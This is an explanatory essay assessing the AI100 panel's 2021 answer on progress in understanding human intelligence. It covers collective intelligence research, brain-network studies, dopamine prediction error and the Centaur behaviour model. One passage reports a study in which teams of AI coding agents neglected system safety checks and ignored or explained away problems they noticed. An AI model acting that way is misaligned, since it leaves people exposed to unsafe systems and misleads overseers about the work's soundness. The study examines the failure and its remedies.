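# The AI100 panel's 2021 judgment on progress in understanding human intelligence

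## What the 2021 panel was asked and what it answered

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), based at Stanford University, is an assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) and its influence on society. Every five years its standing committee recruits a panel of researchers to write a report on the state of the field. Three reports have appeared, in 2016, 2021 and 2026. The 2021 panel answered 14 questions, most about machines or what governments, companies and the public should do with them. The fourth, which AI100 calls Standing Question 4 (SQ4), was "How much have we progressed in understanding the key mysteries of human intelligence?" The panel answered it in September 2021 with a short essay and 26 notes.

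In a founding memo, Eric Horvitz, the computer scientist who proposed AI100 to Stanford, listed neuroscience and the philosophy of mind among the topics for future panels. In *Reflections and Framing*, Horvitz (2014) wrote that decades of research had produced little genuine knowledge of how the brain computes, and that people who called their systems "brain-inspired" were relying largely on intuition. The project began in December 2014, according to Grosz and Stone (2018) in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*.

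The first AI100 panel did not address progress in understanding human intelligence, and it had no standing questions to answer. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) looked at how AI might change a typical North American city in eight domains, such as transportation, healthcare and education. The panel used human intelligence only as a point of comparison. It placed thermostats, Go programs and brains on one multi-dimensional spectrum of intelligence, remarked that nothing else yet matched people for versatility, and found no "general purpose" AI in any approach it considered. It did not examine how people come to be so versatile. The 2021 panel therefore had no AI100 answer from 2016 to compare against when it wrote about progress over the previous five years.

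The standing questions were meant to solve that problem. In the preface to AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), the standing committee recalled Horvitz's remark that it takes at least two points to define a line, and suggested 12 questions that later panels could answer again. The other two of the report's 14 questions came from workshops held in 2019. Smith (2026) reports in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* that the 2026 panel answered the same 12. The 2021 answer to SQ4 is therefore the first of two that can be compared.

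A panel of seventeen people, chaired by Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, wrote the 2021 report. The preface describes them as experts in AI from computer science, engineering, law, political science, policy, sociology and economics. That list does not include psychology or neuroscience, although one member, Steven Sloman, is a professor of cognitive, linguistic and psychological sciences at Brown. SQ4 is therefore best read as a survey of the study of the mind by a panel mostly from outside that field.

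### Away from mental horsepower

In *SQ4. How much have we progressed in understanding the key mysteries*, the AI100 panel began with a change in what researchers mean by intelligence. In the early days of AI, the panel wrote, the usual view was that intelligence is a distinct capacity for processing information, that it could be measured in any sufficiently complex system, and that people had more or less of it. The panel called that view rare today. Researchers now study how people adapt and succeed. They still ask how people interpret complicated inputs, solve hard problems and reach sensible judgments quickly, but they also ask how people handle emotionally delicate relationships, how feelings and bodily signals guide decisions, and how one person works out what another intends.

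The work belongs to cognitive science, the study of how minds work, which draws on psychology, neuroscience, linguistics, philosophy and computing. The panel listed several kinds of evidence. Cognitive psychologists run experiments on mental performance. Psychometricians measure how people differ in what they can do. Cognitive neuroscientists study how the brain carries out mental and social processes. Researchers in collective intelligence study a group's ability to solve problems, which they treat as a property of the group and not only of its members. AI offers something like a proof of concept, because if a program can perform a human skill in a certain way, perhaps people do it that way too. The panel judged that collective intelligence, neuroscience and AI had inspired more of the recent developments than cognitive psychology or psychometrics had.

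The panel may have moved on from psychometrics too quickly. Citing a 2011 handbook, it wrote that work on intelligence had "splintered" because a single dimension like IQ does not adequately capture a person's problem-solving potential, and that empathy, impulse control and storytelling matter just as much. Yet the single dimension has a solid statistical basis. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor general intelligence, or *g*. *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome* (Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues, 2026) reports that *g* typically accounts for about 40% of the variation in test performance. People's ranking on *g* barely depends on which tests researchers choose, and it also predicts education, job performance and health. None of this contradicts the panel outright, since *g* leaves more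 than half the variation unexplained and the usual tests aren't designed to measure empathy or storytelling. But many researchers who use brain imaging to study intelligence still try to explain *g*, and much of the panel's own passage on neuroscience is about it.

The body of the answer has three headings: collective intelligence, cognitive neuroscience and computational modeling. Under the first, the panel argued that most of the knowledge people rely on day to day is in other people's heads, and it cited evidence that turn-taking and empathy predict a group's performance better than its members' IQs do. This idea frames the whole answer. In the opening paragraph, the panel described individuals as cogs in a larger intellectual machine and singled out shared intentionality, the human capacity to form and pursue a goal together with others, as something that may require a human body and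 culture. The emphasis matches the research of one panelist, Sloman, who co-wrote work cited in three of the 26 notes.

### Three ideas about the brain

Under cognitive neuroscience, AI100's panel described three "partially competing" ideas that had each won some consensus.

One concerns efficient processing. Working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and executive control (directing attention and keeping to a goal) are central to the kind of intelligence that helps with every task. The panel reported growing recognition that the efficiency of higher-order processing matters more than overall speed, and that this efficiency depends on how the brain organizes the work as well as how quickly it does it. Both points rest on one 2017 paper by Anna-Lena Schubert, Dirk Hagemann and Gidon Frischkorn. A common earlier explanation for differences in intelligence was that some people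 have faster neurons.

Another idea is that more able people have more efficient patterns of connection between brain regions. The panel gave no reference for this. It noted that this idea and the idea about processing both fit the dominant view, which links intelligence to higher-level areas in the parietal and frontal cortex, toward the top and front of the brain.

The idea the panel called "more radical" is that intelligence is distributed across the entire brain. The chief feature of human intelligence, on this account, is flexibility, meaning that people keep updating what they know and their brains keep predicting what they will sense next. The physical basis is plasticity, the brain's ability to change, in a "small-world" network. Such a network has densely connected local clusters and some long-range links that let distant clusters exchange information. The panel's source was a 2018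 paper by the neuroscientist Aron Barbey, who named the proposal network neuroscience theory.

Several groups have tested this theory's predictions. The basic method is to treat the brain as a graph, with regions as nodes and connections as edges, and check whether features of a person's graph correlate with that person's *g*. In an early test, Barbey's group gave 297 undergraduates a long battery of cognitive tests and then scanned their brains at rest. According to *Study: Network neuroscience theory best predictor of intelligence* (University of Illinois, 2022), the theory stressed weak connections, which involve fewer neural linkages but allow flexible problem-solving.

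*The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome* (January 2026), also co-authored by Barbey, tested the theory on a larger sample of 831 healthy young adults from the Human Connectome Project, a public collection of brain scans. The researchers modeled each brain's anatomical wiring together with its patterns of activity. The results supported the theory in four ways: general intelligence engaged many networks, relied on weak long-range connections, recruited regions that coordinate how networks interact, and depended on a small-world architecture.

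A team at the University of Michigan came to a different conclusion about the small-world part in the same month. M. Fiona Molloy, Chandra Sripada and their colleagues analyzed resting brain activity in 5,937 children aged 9 and 10, then repeated the analysis on 847 adults. They calculated nine properties of the whole network, including small-worldness and global efficiency, which measures how easily information can travel across the brain. *Global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study* (Petrova, 2026) reports that none of the nine had a meaningful relationship with general ability, and that combining them barely helped. Measures of individual regions did much better. In the children, 15 of 16 were significantly linked to general ability. Together, the regional measures recovered 36 to 39% of the predictive power of a model that used all of the more than 87,000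 connections.

The adults in this analysis also came from the Human Connectome Project, so differences between the people studied probably do not explain the disagreement. A more likely explanation is that the Michigan team reduced the layout of each whole brain to single numbers and used only activity data, while Barbey's group modeled wiring and activity together. Both sets of results are evidence against intelligence being located in a single part of the brain. They differ on whether "small-world" describes something that distinguishes more able people from less able ones, or only how human brains look in general.

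Anatomical studies can draw on much larger samples. In a preprint from April 2026, Buchanan and colleagues mapped the brain wiring of 38,824 people aged 26 to 84, using scans that trace how water moves along nerve fibers. They divided each brain into 85 regions. When they measured connections by streamline count, a rough index of how much wiring runs between two regions, 72 of the 85 regions showed a significant association with *g*, and these were spread across every lobe. This supports the claim that intelligence is distributed, but nearly all the parietal regions also showed strong links, which is some evidence for the older view.

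The effects are small. For whole-network measures of streamline count, the median standardized coefficient was 0.18, which means that someone one standard deviation higher on the wiring measure would score, on average, about a fifth of a standard deviation higher on *g*. Squaring the coefficient suggests that the measure accounts for roughly 3% of the differences between people. Some of that may reflect brain size, because streamline count correlates at 0.80 with total brain volume. When the researchers corrected for regional volume, the average regional association fell from 0.10 to 0.03. They caution that the correction has limitations, but the drop is a reason to be wary of treating these figures as evidence of more *efficient* wiring.

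The theory borrows from network control theory, which models how an input at one region can push the whole brain from one state to another. It uses this to explain fluid intelligence, the capacity to solve new problems without prior experience, and crystallized intelligence, the accumulation and use of knowledge. But *Structural and dynamic functional controllability* found that the various control measures overlap, which limits how far researchers can tie any one of them to a distinct kind of intelligence.

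The distributed part of the "radical" idea has held up fairly well since 2021, but the small-world part is in dispute. These tests have hardly addressed continual updating and prediction, the part the panel considered most important, because scans of people at rest or of their nerve fibers don't show how people revise their beliefs.

### Models, and what remained unsolved

The third heading, computational modeling, covers attempts to build cognitive models, which describe how people perform a particular mental task precisely enough to run on a computer. AI100's panel described a field that has swung for decades between logic and neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns by adjusting many simple connected units. By 2021 neural networks were ahead, mostly because of their success in AI. Ideas from machine learning had also helped neuroscientists understand the brain's dopamine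 system. Language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and adaptable to many tasks, had created new opportunities for studying language. The panel left open for later reports whether a model that predicts behavior accurately for unclear reasons is better than a less accurate one with a clear logic.

The panel came closest to answering "how much" in the essay's last part, on the state of the art. There it named three things that researchers had not worked out.

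- **How people integrate information.** A person solving a problem combines several senses, a brain, a body, objects such as pen and paper, and other people. The panel saw a lot of evidence that this ability supports humanity's more remarkable achievements. How people do it "remains largely mysterious".
- **Intentional action and agency.** Researchers increasingly recognized the importance of acting on purpose, sharing purposes with others, and free will. The panel found little fundamental progress in building rigorous models of any of these.
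- **Consciousness.** The panel called its nature an open question and reported a split. Some researchers see progress, and the example in the notes is integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with the degree to which a system forms a unified whole. Others think the field is no nearer to knowing how to build a conscious agent than it was in the 1970s, when the philosopher Thomas Nagel asked what it is like to be a bat.

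The panel doubted that understanding intelligence requires understanding consciousness. It also thought the matter had become less pressing, partly because researchers had come to see how much of human thinking is not conscious. It gave no such reasons for playing down the gaps in integration and agency, which weaken its own account most. If people are intelligent chiefly because they pool knowledge and pursue goals together, then a science of intelligence without rigorous models of shared goals lacks its central part.

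The panel judged overall progress to be modest. It said the cognitive sciences "continue to search for a paradigm" that will last, and that this search has produced useful perspectives and methods.

### Three questions in one wording

AI and cognitive science began with a common goal, and researchers assumed that making computers smart would necessarily teach them something about people, Sloman told The Brown Daily Herald for *AI100 report hones in on latest social, ethical issues around artificial intelligence* (2021). It has since become clear, Sloman said, that machines have kinds of intelligence that humans lack. Without the assumption that building smart computers explains people, SQ4's question about progress on human intelligence could mean any of three things: what researchers know about human intelligence, what AI has contributed to that knowledge, or how close AI has come to human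 ability. Readers could easily assume the third meaning because the question appears in a report on AI.

Most of the panel's answer, including the sections on groups and the brain and the list of unsolved problems, is about what researchers do and do not know about human intelligence. The panel wrote less about AI's contribution, mostly in the passages on dopamine, neural network models and research tools, and did not try to estimate how much of the progress was due to AI.

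SQ4 addresses how close machines have come to human intelligence only in passing. The panel wrote that AI was developing in ways that help it work with people rather than imitate them, but noted "remarkable parallels" between individual minds and deep learning systems in perception and memory. The main discussion belongs to SQ5, which covers the prospects for more general AI, according to the full list of questions reprinted in AIhub's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)* (2021). Narrow AI does well on specific tasks but cannot carry its skill to others. General AI (AGI) would have the flexibility and adaptability of human intelligence, though there is no agreed test for it. A machine could beat people at many tasks without anyone learning how people do them, so success under SQ5 would not by itself show that the panel had been too pessimistic under SQ4.

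SQ4 calls for an amount, but the panel gave no score, no probability and no date by which any mystery should be solved. Later readers therefore can't judge the answer right or wrong as a whole and have to check its claims one at a time. Some are fairly easy to check, such as the statement that a group's performance does not depend on its members' IQs. The claim of "little fundamental progress" on agency is harder, because someone must first decide what would count as fundamental. The claim in the essay's final sentence is the hardest, because the panel wrote that insights from the study of people "seem essential" to building machines that we would truly judge intelligent but gave no test for when a machine would qualify. The insights it meant were perspectives such as collective cognition, and methods such as cognitive neuroscience and recent computational modeling.

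## Intelligence as a property of groups

Collective cognition, one of the perspectives the panel named in that final passage, is the most distinctive idea in its answer. The panel argues that people rely on knowledge that others hold, and that a group's performance does not depend on its members' IQs. It concludes that a theory of the single mind, however good, leaves out part of what makes people intelligent. The two premises are independent. If people borrow most of what they know, such a theory is incomplete even if groups of clever people reliably perform well.

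According to the panel, a crowd can be surprisingly insightful when many people with relevant knowledge contribute independently, without pressure to conform. A group that talks things over can also outperform individuals, especially if its members are expected to challenge one another. But groups can also go wrong, and the panel cited research in which information bubbles led even rational decision-makers to split into incompatible camps.

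### Knowledge in other people's heads

The panel cites *The Knowledge Illusion*, a 2018 book by Philip Fernbach and the panelist Steven Sloman, for its claim that other members of the community hold most everyday knowledge. The panel's boldest claim about shared knowledge therefore came from one member's own research, though that is no reason to reject it.

The best-known experimental support is the illusion of explanatory depth, which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described in 2002. People think they understand how ordinary things work better than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the original procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 items such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four items, answered a question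 that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Ratings were lower after explaining than before. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of a person who feels sure of how a toilet works and may be surprised at how hard it is to explain. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for movie plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

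This illusion alone doesn't establish that there is a collective mind. People might overrate their understanding because they confuse having access to knowledge with having it, as when someone with a plumber nearby feels they understand plumbing. Sloman co-wrote a 2019 paper proposing this, but Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, list several rival explanations, including some that don't involve other people. For example, people may look at a device's visible parts and neglect the hidden ones, or mistake knowing what it does for knowing how it works.

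In the first experiment by Meyers and colleagues, 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, tried to explain one, and then rated all six again. Ratings fell for the devices they had not explained as well as for the one they had. The effect held in two further experiments, which added a comparison group that copied out a text instead of explaining anything. Trying to explain a zipper even lowered people's ratings of how well they understood how snow forms. The drop therefore seems to be partly a general loss of confidence, and it doesn't show exactly which knowledge a person lacks. The illusion is good evidence that people know less than they think, but it doesn't measure how much of the missing knowledge their neighbors have, so the panel's "majority" is better read as a plausible generalization than as a research finding.

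### The group factor and its critics

The claim about IQ rests on a single reference. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues asked whether groups have anything like *g*, the common factor behind individuals' test scores. Psychologists find *g* by giving people many different tests and running a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying variables that could account for the correlations between scores. Woolley's team did the same with groups.

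In their first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made collective moral judgments and negotiated over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, with an average correlation of 0.28. One factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores, and the next for 18%. The researchers called the first factor *c*, for collective intelligence. Each group then played checkers against a computer, and *c* predicted the result fairly well, with a correlation of 0.52. The members' average intelligence had a correlation of 0.18 with the result, which was not statistically significant. A second study, of 152 groups with two to five members, found nearly the same factor structure. The two studies involved 699 people.

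In the second study, 63 people also did an architectural design task alone, and their intelligence scores predicted how well they did (a correlation of 0.33). When groups did the same task, the members' average score was not a significant predictor of the group's performance.

Woolley and colleagues then looked for what correlates with *c*. Across both studies, its correlation was 0.15 with the members' average intelligence, 0.19 with the top scorer's, and 0.26 with the members' average social sensitivity, measured by a test in which people infer mental states from pictures of eyes. Among groups that wore badges recording who spoke, those in which a few people dominated the conversation tended to have lower *c* (a correlation of −0.41). Squaring these correlations shows that average intelligence is associated with about 2% of the variance in *c*, social sensitivity with 7%, and uneven turn-taking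 with 17%.

These numbers support the panel's statement that turn-taking and empathy predict a group's performance better than IQ does, but not the stronger statement that performance "does not depend on" members' IQs. Both intelligence correlations in the pooled data were small but statistically significant, and the paper concluded that *c* appears to depend partly on the composition of the group, such as its members' average intelligence. Of the predictors the panel mentioned, only turn-taking exists solely when people are together, since social sensitivity is an individual trait that a psychologist can test one person at a time.

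*Smart groups of smart people*, by Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017), presented a stronger challenge, based on three studies with 312 people. Individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Turn-taking and the number of women, which Woolley's team had also linked to *c*, did not have the predicted effects. When Bates and Gupta combined two of the studies in a statistical model that estimates the factor underlying the group scores, individual IQ fully explained that factor.

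Part of the gap between 2% and 80% probably comes from the choice of tasks. In *g versus c*, a review of this literature, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) noted that Bates and Gupta used several tests closely tied to *g*, such as finding missing letters and completing visual patterns. Woolley's groups also brainstormed and typed. Members' IQs are likely to matter when a group takes an IQ test together. Bates and Gupta's studies were also small, with 26, 40 and 40 groups.

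Woolley and several collaborators answered the critics with a much larger dataset. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. The best predictor of this factor was how the group collaborated, followed by individual skill and the make-up of the group. Carnegie Mellon University's press release, *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021), described collaboration as about twice as important as individual skill.

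It isn't clear how strong that defense is. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, point out that the 22 studies were all the team's own, that only about half had been published, and that the analysis left out published studies using other tests, most of which disagree. The 2021 review by Rowe and colleagues had already found that every attempt by Woolley and affiliated researchers to reproduce the *c* factor succeeded, while every independent attempt failed at least in part. The same review partly supports the panel, because average IQ barely correlated with group performance on separate tasks (0.06), compared with 0.26 for *c*. But the IQ figure came from only five samples, and three older meta-analyses had put the correlation between average IQ and group performance at 0.28. About 80% of the samples were too small to detect correlations of this size reliably.

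Even the work in print in September 2021, which included Bates and Gupta's paper, the 2021 review and the reply by Riedl and colleagues, therefore did not justify the panel's unqualified wording. The panel could more defensibly have written that members' IQs are often a weak guide to a group's performance, and that the way members interact matters as well. That claim is enough for the panel's argument, because a theory of the single mind will miss anything that interaction adds to the sum of individual abilities. It may be more useful to ask when interaction adds something. *When Collaboration Beats Ability*, a preprint based on a multiplayer online game, reports that teams of mixed ability can outperform high-ability teams when the task demands coordination.

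### People and machines on one team

The panel reasoned that people and machines will probably play different roles. People can share intentions, perhaps only because of their bodies and culture, while machines can store huge amounts of data and process and exchange it very quickly. On this basis, the panel said that AI was developing to support people rather than mimic them.

The panel described a program from Facebook AI Research that had reached the state of the art in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, partly through a search procedure that resembles reasoning about other players' minds. But the panel wrote that it was not yet clear whether strategies that machines learn with one another would carry over to human partners.

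Later work with language models suggests that the difficulty is real. *Social Reasoning and the Ecology of Thought* (Samiei, 2026) summarizes several such experiments, which Cameron Jones of Stony Brook University presented at a workshop in Montreal in March 2026. In collaborative communication tasks, language models coordinated effectively with other AI systems, and people often couldn't tell whether their partner was a person or a model. Yet human-model pairs did not develop as robust a mutual understanding as human pairs did. In conversational tests of whether people can tell a machine from a person, judges took some models for human at least as often as they did real people. On this evidence, models were better at passing as human than at working with humans, which is nearly the reverse of what the panel described. Jones added that people are naturally cooperative and may make up for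 a model's weaknesses without noticing, so a smooth conversation is poor evidence that the model is a good teammate.

Another speaker, Ashton Anderson of the University of Toronto, treated support as something developers have to train a program to provide. Chess programs have been stronger than any human for decades, but they are surprisingly little help to people trying to learn. Anderson's lab first built programs that imitate human players at various skill levels. It then trained a stronger program to alternate moves with one of these weaker partners, and rewarded it when the pair succeeded. The stronger program lost a little playing strength, and the weaker partner did much better. Because the partner was a program standing in for a person, the result does not yet prove that people would benefit as much. It does suggest that the panel's contrast between supporting people and mimicking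 them is too sharp, since Anderson's lab used programs that mimic people to train a more supportive one.

Being well supported may also lead people to overestimate what they know. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, and predicts that such illusions will grow as access becomes easier. This is only a forecast, but it follows naturally from the panel's idea of borrowed knowledge.

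### Debates inside a model and teams of agents

Some AI systems now show group-like behavior on their own. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary models built on the same base models, using 8,262 problems. Another model labeled the written reasoning for signs of conversation, and its labels agreed substantially with a human rater's. At similar lengths, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to pose and answer questions, and 21 points more likely to shift perspective. On one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 raised objections to its own proposals, while the ordinary model reached a wrong answer without raising any.

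To test whether the internal debate helps, Kim and colleagues went beyond labeling it. In a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, they strengthened an internal feature associated with expressing surprise in conversation, and accuracy improved. They also trained small models with rewards only for correct answers and proper formatting, and the models began to question themselves and shift perspective. Models first trained on conversational examples improved faster than those first trained on monologues.

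This fits the panel's observation that groups reason better when members challenge one another. It fits less well with the idea that AI was not developing to mimic people, because a machine benefited from a habit of human argument. It also counts against treating the benefits of debate as proof that intelligence belongs to groups, since a single network can get some of those benefits by itself. The network still lacks shared intentionality, which requires more than one party to share a goal.

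Teams of AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and act on their own, come closer. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which one agent acted as project manager and eight wrote code. People do these jobs in software companies, so the roles are not obviously different from human ones. Every agent in a team ran on the same model. The researchers, two of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, repeated the experiment with five Anthropic models.

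In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which was fatal if missed. They were asked to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They could not meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating even 27 of them at $4,000 each would exceed the budget. The experiment measured how the agents balanced the two goals. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. More capable models did not have larger gaps in general, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on a different task.

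This is in some ways a cleaner test of the panel's idea than the human studies, because the members were copies of one model and the main difference was organization. Woolley's team could not give every group identical members. However, the test involved a choice between safety and cost, and it was designed so that a lower safety score came with a better cost score. The teams therefore behaved differently from their members without necessarily being less intelligent.

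Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole system was safe, and more likely to ignore or explain away problems they saw. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models, but did not reliably close the gap. Neither did having agents review each other's work or telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and give one agent the authority to fix problems anywhere in the system.

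People also fail in this way, so the agents' keeping to their own assignments despite common goals doesn't show that machines lack shared intentionality, or that the agents failed because they had no body or culture. The researchers took the idea of diffused responsibility from studies of human bystanders and of disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Success wouldn't show that the agents shared intentions either. According to Samiei, Beba Cibralic of the research organization RAND argued at the Montreal workshop that there are still no solid grounds for attributing intentions to AI systems, and without intentions there is nothing for them to share.

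## AI systems as models of the human mind

A program can serve as a proof of concept for how people or animals do something even if it has no intentions. The best example in the 2021 answer is reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards and punishments rather than correct answers. The AI100 panel called it a "goldmine of ideas" about how brains learn, because researchers can link each element of the theory to processes in cells.

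### Dopamine and the prediction error

Dopamine is a chemical messenger in the brain, and neuroscientists have long associated the neurons that release it with reward. *Dopamine and the Development of Executive Dysfunction in Autism Spectrum Disorders* (2015) describes a more precise interpretation, in which these neurons signal a change in how much reward the animal expects. Reinforcement learning has a quantity of exactly this kind, the temporal difference error, or prediction error for short:

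δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here *s* is the animal's situation a moment ago, *s′* is its situation now, and *r* is any reward it has just received. *V* is the future reward the animal expects in a given situation. The discount factor γ, a number between zero and one, makes distant rewards count for less. The error δ is positive when things turn out better than expected, negative when they turn out worse, and zero when they turn out as expected.

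Suppose a monkey sees a light and then gets juice worth 1, and γ is 1, so the delay doesn't matter. Before any learning, the monkey expects nothing, so the light produces no error and the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. The learning rule then raises the value of the light by a fraction of that error. If the fraction is a tenth, the light is worth 0.1 after one trial, and the next juice produces an error of 0.9.

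After many trials the light is worth 1. The juice now produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, because the monkey fully expects it. The light, which comes without warning, produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. If the experimenter withholds the juice, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

| Stage of training | Value of the light | Error when the light appears | Error when juice arrives | Error if juice is withheld |
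|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After 1 trial | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| After 10 trials | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.35 | −0.65 |
| After many trials | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

*The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) sets out the standard view that short bursts of activity in dopamine neurons carry this error, and that the signal moves from the reward to the cue as the animal learns. *Updating dopamine reward signals* (2013) describes a task in which monkeys worked through several steps with a changing chance of reward. The responses of their dopamine neurons rose and fell across the steps much as the equation predicts.

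In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed a rival account of dopamine in the journal *Science*. Their model, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), works backward from the reward to its possible causes. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, dopamine in this model conveys that one event causes another rather than conveying a prediction error. In the model, the animal's memory of earlier events fades more slowly when rewards are further apart.

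Reasoning backward can give a very different answer from reasoning forward. Suppose a bell rings before every delivery of juice, but only one ring in ten leads to juice. The connection looks weak when reasoning forward from the bell, because most rings bring no juice, but perfect when reasoning backward from the juice, because a bell always came first.

Researchers can test the two theories by observing the order in which dopamine signals appear. In the worked example, the response to the light and the dip for missing juice grow at the same rate. In versions of the standard theory where the error moves back gradually from reward to cue, the dip may come first. ANCCR predicts a late dip, because an animal must learn what the cue leads to before a missing reward means anything to it. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports that the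 response to the cue emerged after about 25 trials without the expected reward, and the dip only after about 107.

That result is strong evidence against the simplest version of the standard theory, but according to the same paper, a modified version might fit. In that version, animals first link the cue to the reward and only later learn when the reward is due.

Another experiment seemed to favor the standard theory. Qian and colleagues weakened the link between a cue and a reward by giving animals extra rewards. Extra rewards that came without a cue weakened the link more than those that followed a second cue, and the researchers concluded that animals reason forward. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026), which defends ANCCR, calls this conclusion premature. Animals may treat two cues for the same reward as partly interchangeable, in which case a reward after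 either cue would help preserve the original link. This defense works only if the animals in Qian's task did generalize between the cues.

The dispute leaves the panel's claim mostly intact, because both theories are consistent with the broad consensus the panel reported, that dopamine is central to learning, motivation, habit and addiction, among other things. The panel was sensible not to say that dopamine *is* a prediction error, since Nasser and colleagues had already reviewed evidence that the signal does much more than attach value to cues. A more important limitation is that monkeys have this signal too. It may explain a good deal about how people learn from rewards, but it can't by itself explain the abilities that most interested the panel, which are those that people have and monkeys don't, such as sharing goals.

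### Prediction against explanation

The prediction-error theory combines numerical predictions with a clear logic. When the dips came late, researchers could tell which of its assumptions was in doubt. The panel left open which quality to prefer when no theory offers both. It used deep learning, which relies on neural networks with many layers, as its example of accurate prediction without a clear reason. It contrasted this with Bayesian modeling, which it described as logic infused with probabilities. For the debate, the panel cited *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, a 2017 paper in which Brendan Lake and three colleagues argued that machines should build causal models of the world that support explanation, as well as recognize patterns.

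In 2021 this choice was still fairly abstract, because no single neural network could predict human behavior across most of experimental psychology. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) set out to build one. They pointed out that most theories of the mind cover a single domain. Prospect theory, for example, is an influential account of how people make choices, but it doesn't explain how they learn, plan or explore.

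The team collected data from 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices, and rewrote each experiment as plain text. They then further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict what each participant did next, and named the result Centaur. They left the original model unchanged and added adjustable parameters equal to 0.15% of the original number. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

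For the main test, the team held back a tenth of the participants in each experiment. They scored each model by its average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to what people actually chose. Centaur scored 0.44, the untuned Llama 0.58, and a collection of cognitive models that researchers had designed for particular tasks 0.56. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 56% and 57% for people's actual choices. Centaur's average lead was moderate, but it beat the specialized models in all but one experiment. Llama came almost level with the specialized models, even though it had no special training in psychology.

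The team also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in its training data. One was a version of the two-step task, which researchers use to separate habit from planning, with magic carpets instead of the spaceships in the training version. In another, people chose repeatedly among three options with uncertain payoffs. A third used logic questions based on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The table converts the published scores into the typical probability that each model gave to people's actual responses.

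| Test | Centaur | Untuned Llama | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Two-step task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Choice among three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic questions | 19% | 15% | none |

Once the task changed to three options, the specialized model was hardly better than random guessing, which would give 33%. Centaur transferred much better, although its training data included similar tasks with more than three options. The logic questions were a harder test, because the team had kept all studies of logical reasoning out of the training data. Centaur again beat Llama, but not by enough to show that it predicts well on these questions. LSAT questions normally have five possible answers, and if these did too, random guessing would have done about as well as Centaur.

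Binz and colleagues also let Centaur run on its own choices, so early mistakes could build up. In a task that measures how people explore, Centaur averaged 54.1 points, close to the human average of 52.8. In the two-step task, it reproduced the range of human strategies, with some runs based on habit, some on planning and some on a mixture. This is better evidence than prediction alone, because a model can predict a person's next choice well just by following that person's earlier ones.

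### The objection about mechanism

Critics mostly accept that Centaur predicts behavior but deny that this amounts to a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls the claim that Centaur is a unified model of cognition a category error. It argues that Centaur proposes no mechanisms of cognition, so it is a step toward a model of behavior rather than toward a theory of what produces behavior. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that if researchers compare only outputs, a system that thinks and one that doesn't can get the same score. Treating the two as equivalent requires functionalism, here the view that only what a system does matters, not how it does it. The critics say Centaur's developers assumed this view without defending it.

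*Not Even Wrong* adds that the same method could fit data from any domain, human or not. Binz and colleagues report that in economic games, Centaur predicted people's responses with 64% accuracy and an artificial agent's with only 35%, a gap that human participants had also shown. This doesn't answer the objection, because training on human choices made Centaur specific to humans, and training on data from another domain might have produced an equally good model of that domain.

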